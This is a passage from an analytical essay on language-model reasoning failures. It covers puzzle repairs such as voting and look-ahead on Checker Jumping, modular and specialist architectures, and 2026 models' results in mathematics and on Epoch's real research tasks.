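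This repair supplied the strategy, a reliable memory for the position of the disks and a way to catch errors, but it did not supply any of the moves. A small model can therefore apply the puzzle's rules correctly in almost any position, and Lawsen's test showed that larger models can write out the method. The failure on this puzzle doesn't seem to come from an inability to explain the procedure or to do a single step. That is a problem for Zhang's view that models can explain procedures but lack a proper way to carry them out, at least where each step is simple.

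The same repair does not work for every puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried it on Checker Jumping and found that the errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. When a model gets a step wrong more than half the time, voting only confirms the wrong answer. So whenever the votes for the next move disagreed, the model worked out eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then voted on the next move using these longer attempts. The table shows how often each approach solved the whole puzzle.

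| Model | Checkers of each color | Single steps | Single steps with voting | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 did far better with 14 or 16 checkers of each color than with 13, even though the larger puzzles have longer solutions, which accumulated noise cannot explain. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. GPT-5.2 could get some of these steps right if it had started from an earlier position, but not if its reply began at the hard step.

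This looks like a disconnection, because the model could find the right move by looking ahead but not otherwise, just as Llama 3 could name the capital of Russia in answer to some questions but not others. Looking ahead used only the strategy already in the prompt and the model's own attempts, so it did not supply the moves. But it also used more computation, and both OpenAI models were on a low reasoning setting, so more written reasoning might have had the same effect.

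### Systems built from specialists

Other researchers have divided the work by function, as Mahowald and colleagues suggested. In 2025 Webb and colleagues published a planner whose modules do jobs similar to those neuroscientists attribute to different parts of the brain. One module breaks a goal into smaller goals, another proposes actions, another checks those actions against the rules, and others predict and evaluate the results. On problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, the planner did better than the same kind of language model working alone, even when that model wrote out its reasoning.

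Each module is a language model with its own instructions, so the planner adds no new kind of mechanism. If a model proposes an illegal move but rejects the same move when its only job is to check it, the model must have had some grasp of the rule when it proposed the move. The planner adds an arrangement that makes the model use the rule at the right time. This arrangement is a connection, but it is also a procedure for planning that the designers supplied.

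In the same year, AlKhamissi and colleagues introduced the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, which puts the specialists inside the model. They divided each layer of a trained model into four parts and trained them to specialize in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Switching off one specialist mostly harmed performance on tasks in its own field. On reasoning tests, the system matched or beat comparable models without specialists.

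This shows that developers can build the separation Mahowald and colleagues had in mind without making a model worse. But if a lack of separate parts were the main reason models reason badly, separating them should produce a large and general improvement. A model that only matches competing models on some tests is weak support for that idea. The effect of switching off a specialist is also unsurprising, because the researchers had trained it to specialize.

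Models that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory are a clearer case of a missing part. Such a memory must eventually lose details of a long text. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes training such models to use a search tool that finds every occurrence of a pattern in the text. The trained models then solved problems about networks with 1,000 points, larger than any they had trained on. The tool gave them access to the text, but they had to learn when to search and how to use the results.

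### The models of 2026

The newest model in these puzzle studies is GPT-5.2, and later models are much stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that introduced that model in September 2026, lists scores of 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player must discover. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI got the second score with a repair, an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in the comparison ran under less favorable conditions. The adapter gave the model no information about the games, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preserving its reasoning and how much from a better model.

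The newsletter Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped". In a looped transformer, information passes through some layers more than once, much as in back-patching. If the description is right, the loop might help with two-step questions. Testing this would require comparing the model with a version trained the same way but without the loop.

High scores on hard problems also don't show whether the old failures are gone. In November 2026, the best models showed a new contrast between strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI (November 2026), in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", gave six models tasks from the research group's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about equal on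 Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) reports that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI". The AI was GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI also released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of computation.

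A model that can do this does not lack the ability to produce new ideas. One explanation for the contrast is that mathematicians see the best of many attempts. In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026). That is an extraordinary result, but the model made no reported progress on about nine problems in ten. Someone who saw a random attempt would judge the model very differently from someone who read only the successes.

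Mathematics also has reliable ways to reject a bad attempt. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP come in a form that a computer can check, and Khanna, Putterman and Song verified the new method themselves. Epoch's research tasks had no such checker, and a model that prefers its own work to something better is unlikely to check itself well. This suggests that the model is weaker at judging ideas than at inventing them. It may lack judgment, or have it and fail to apply it to its own drafts. A fair test would give the model the time and instructions to write several drafts, then compare its choice among them with an expert's. Better judgment would help only if the model had passed over a good draft.

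### When training alone removes a failure

Many failures have disappeared without anyone adding a tool, a module or a better prompt. GPT-5, for example, had no trouble with the comprehension questions and deduction tests that earlier models often got wrong. Each side of the dispute can offer its own explanation for such improvements.

If training removes a failure, people who blamed a missing or disconnected part can say that training built or connected it. Those who denied that the earlier model understood can say that the new one does, or that it has learned more patterns and will fail elsewhere. Those who blamed the test can say that the model has learned to cope with the test's demands. The improvement makes no difference to people who think text alone can never provide meaning.

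These explanations predict different things about the model before and after training. If training connected something, the information should have been readable beforehand and should have started to affect the answers afterward. Laubrock found this when training OLMo 2 to judge who had written a news article. If training built a new part, researchers should be able to find a mechanism that was absent before, as they did in the network that learned to add modulo 113. If the model only learned more patterns, it should improve most on questions like those in its training and less on new uses of the same concept. If it only learned to handle the test's extra demands, the earlier model should do just as well once someone removes them.

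Developers could make these comparisons for their largest models because they can save copies at every stage of training. Outside researchers can make the comparisons only for models whose developers also publish the earlier versions.
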